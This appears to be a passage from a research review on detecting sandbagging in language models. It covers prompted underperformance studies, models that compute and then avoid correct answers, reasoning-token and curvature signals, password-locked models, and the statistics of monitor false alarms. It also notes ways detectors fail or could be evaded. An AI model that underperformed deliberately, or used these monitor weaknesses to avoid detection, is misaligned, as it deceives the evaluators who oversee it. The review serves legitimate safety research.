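*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the best evidence of a model not trying. Llama-3-8B, told to underperform on questions with ten options, chose option E about half the time. This hardly changed when Cacioli rotated the options so that each letter had different content. The model was right 72.1 percent of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 percent when it was at A.

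These figures also show that some of the work of finding the right answer still affected the model's choices. If it had ignored the content of the questions, it would have chosen E equally often whether or not E was correct, so its accuracy on questions where E was correct would have been about 50 percent instead of 72. It also chose F 33 percent of the time when F was correct but only 17.5 percent overall. Two other small models barely complied with the instruction, so this evidence comes from a single model, and it consists only of that model's answers.

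Other models clearly use their knowledge to fail. In tests by Niyigaba and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5 percent on science questions where guessing would give about 25 percent. On a test of 400 such questions, a guesser would get about 100 right, with a standard deviation of about 9. A score of 6.5 percent is only 26 right, which is practically impossible without information about which answers are correct.

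A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is underperforming deliberately. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) describes models that calculate the correct answer and then choose another. But on 78 percent of the exam questions that GPT-4o-mini could normally answer, its reasoning showed an intention to fail and it still submitted the correct answer. Chaudhary also replaced the reasoning behind 2,419 deliberately wrong answers with the model's honest reasoning on the same questions, which restored the correct answer in over 99 percent of cases. However, since honest reasoning usually states the answer, this result does not show that the model had solved the problem when it answered wrongly.

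Some models have reasoned longer when told to lie, which on a multiple-choice test is much the same as deliberately underperforming. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three reasoning models 210 questions and told them to answer truthfully, falsely or without regard for the truth. Lying took about 1.1 times as many reasoning tokens as telling the truth in Gemma-4-e4b, 2.0 times as many in GPT-OSS-120B and 3.1 times as many in Qwen-3.5-9b. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B identified D as correct, noted that a liar must avoid it, and picked A.

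Something other than deception may explain the extra text. Answering without regard for the truth took about as many tokens as lying in two of the models and 29 percent more in Qwen, although the researchers had expected it to take the fewest. The models sometimes spent tokens working out what their unusual role required. The differences are between group averages, and Morales and colleagues don't report how well token count would identify an individual lie. Because lying lengthens the text, it would probably lower directness too, so any test of directness would need a length correction like that of Gjølbye and colleagues.

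Similar activity also seems to occur outside the written reasoning. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the logit lens to a model told to lie and found possible lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and late layers at the formatting tokens before the answer.

The results from Tan and colleagues are harder to classify. The edit restores the right answer, so the hidden state must still contain what the model needs to find it. But the edit comes before the model commits to an answer, so the later layers might finish solving the problem only once the edit has removed the signal to sandbag. The questions were also easy and needed only a one-letter answer, so there was little reasoning to skip. It is also unclear whether Cedar runs something like the weaker model's computation or solves the problem and then imitates a mistake.

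The evidence therefore suggests that models find the right answer and then avoid it, at least when a prompt tells them to fail. An effort score that flagged only low values would tend to miss these models.

### Path statistics and sandbagging

No published experiment appears to have measured curvature, directness or a similar path statistic in a sandbagging model. The closest work studies other kinds of deception.

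*Representations in Motion* (2026) compares the paths a model's representations take through its layers when it is told to lie and when it is told to be honest. In the paper's examples, the paths separate from about layer 9. A classifier distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 33 percent. But the classifier used positions along three chosen directions at each layer, which makes it closer to a probe than to a measure of curvature. The instructions also differed between honesty and lying, so part of the signal may reflect the prompt.

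*Curved Inference II* (2026) proposes using curvature to detect sleeper agents, models with a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. It argues that curvature, unlike a linear probe, gives a continuous signal rather than a yes-or-no boundary and needs no labelled examples of deception. But a probe's output is also continuous until someone sets a threshold, and setting a threshold for curvature requires labelled cases too. Detectors that read activations can also fail on models trained to evade them, and curvature would not be exempt.

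The models from the auditing games are public, so a direct test is possible. Researchers could take answers that Cedar wrote while sandbagging, run the same text through it with and without the password, and repeat this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model the red team made Cedar from. If the password changed curvature only in Cedar, neither the wording of the answers nor the password's own text could explain the difference. The comparison would also have to control for surprisal, because Cedar would probably assign its weak answers a lower probability with the password than without it.

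### What low effort could mean

A low effort score alone could not identify sandbagging, even if the score measured effort perfectly. A model may also do little work because the question is easy, because it remembers the answer, or because it doesn't know how to begin. Evaluators can distinguish sandbagging from these cases by testing the same model on the same questions when it has no reason to fail.

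| Reason for low effort | Usual answer | If the reason to fail is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Right | No change |
| Memorised answer | Right, but often wrong if the question changes slightly | No change |
| Honest inability | Wrong | Little change |
| Sandbagging without trying | Wrong | Effort and accuracy both rise |

A password-locked model stops underperforming when the prompt includes the password. With an ordinary model, an auditor would have to try adding noise, retraining the model, or using a prompt that looks less like a test. Noise and retraining sometimes also improve models that were not deliberately underperforming. Retraining on another model's solution may also change the model's writing style, which could alter curvature without changing how hard the model is reasoning.

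Any comparison of sandbagged and honest answers must stay within one model. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that reads only the text in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. It caught 89 percent of sandbagged answers when the data mixed several models, but 2 percent when all the answers came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

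Making the prompt look less like a test creates a similar problem, because any change in curvature might reflect only the framing. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations that distinguished test-like prompts from deployment-like ones with an AUROC of about 0.81, but the direction did not predict which questions the model would sandbag.

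### One answer or a whole test

If a model sandbags 1 answer in 1,000, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those answers but also flags 5 percent of honest ones, only about 2 percent of the monitor's alarms will be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

Sandbagging can be much easier to detect across a whole test than in a single answer. On a test of 100 questions, this monitor would raise about 5 alarms for an honest model and about 22 for a model that sandbagged 20 of its answers (18 correct alarms and 4 false ones). A rule that flags any test with 11 or more alarms would flag about 1 percent of honest tests and almost every test with 20 sandbagged answers.

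Averaging over many answers can make even a weak score useful. King and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.15 between curvature and next-token entropy, which is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.58. If a score separated sandbagged answers from honest ones that weakly, its average over 100 answers would catch about 92 percent of tests in which every answer was sandbagged, while flagging 5 percent of honest tests. If only 20 of the 100 answers were sandbagged, it would catch about 15 percent.

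These calculations assume that the sandbagging is concentrated in one test. If a model sandbags 1 answer in 1,000 at random, most tests of 100 questions contain no sandbagged answers, and pooling the answers does not help. The calculations also assume that false alarms are independent. Questions on the same topic or in the same format may cause false alarms together, and then 100 answers provide much less information than 100 independent ones.

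The most demanding assumption is that the monitor's false alarm rate is known for this particular test. If the test's questions cause false alarms 15 percent of the time instead of 5, an honest model will reach 11 alarms about nine times in ten. A longer test would make this worse, because averaging reduces random noise but not a consistent error.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) also uses a whole evaluation, but needs only the scores, not the model's internals. It analyses an agent that keeps its total performance below a threshold to avoid detection, and derives a statistical test to distinguish this from incompetence. The test relies on a model of how the agent behaves, and the paper warns that an advanced agent might recognise the risk and sandbag differently.
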